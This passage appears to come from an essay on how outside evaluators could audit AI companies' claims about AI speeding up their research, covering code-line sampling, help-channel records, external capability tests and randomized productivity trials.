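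The share of a company's code written by AI would be one of the easiest claims to audit. An evaluator could pick lines of merged code at random and trace each one to an agent's log or a person's edits. If the true share is about 90%, a sample of roughly 400 lines would estimate it to within three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. The evaluator would have to choose the lines, because a company could pick ones that suit it. Publishing only the overall percentage would reveal almost nothing about how the company trains its models. Tracing lines would be easier if tools labelled AI-written code as they produced it, and Chan and colleagues mention a standard for this proposed by Cursor, which makes a code editor.

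A claim like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would need a different kind of audit. The evaluator would identify the faults the model found in its own training run, count its false alarms, and check which faults engineers fixed and how long similar faults took to find before the model was used.

Some useful records are ones that staff create in their ordinary work. OpenAI reports that posts to one of its main technical help channels fell in 2026, and that one team stopped holding support sessions. It says it knows of no shift to another human-run channel. These changes are indirect evidence that agents are solving problems colleagues used to solve, and respondents can't inflate them as they can survey answers. They don't show that research got faster, since an agent may answer a question badly without the researcher noticing.

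Outsiders without access to company records can still test released models on research tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November. Such tests can show that a model is able to do the work its developer attributes to it, but not how often the developer uses it for that work. They also don't cover any stronger models the developer hasn't released.

The record that would settle how much AI raises staff productivity is missing, understandably, because producing it would slow a company's research. The company would have to randomly assign some projects to teams working without AI, then have people who don't know which teams used it judge the value of the results. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, ten people working without it for a month would produce what they could have produced with it in 12 days. The more useful AI becomes, the more output a company loses by running the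 trial. Giving the comparison teams last year's model instead of none would reduce this loss, but the trial would then measure how much the newer model adds, not the total effect of AI.
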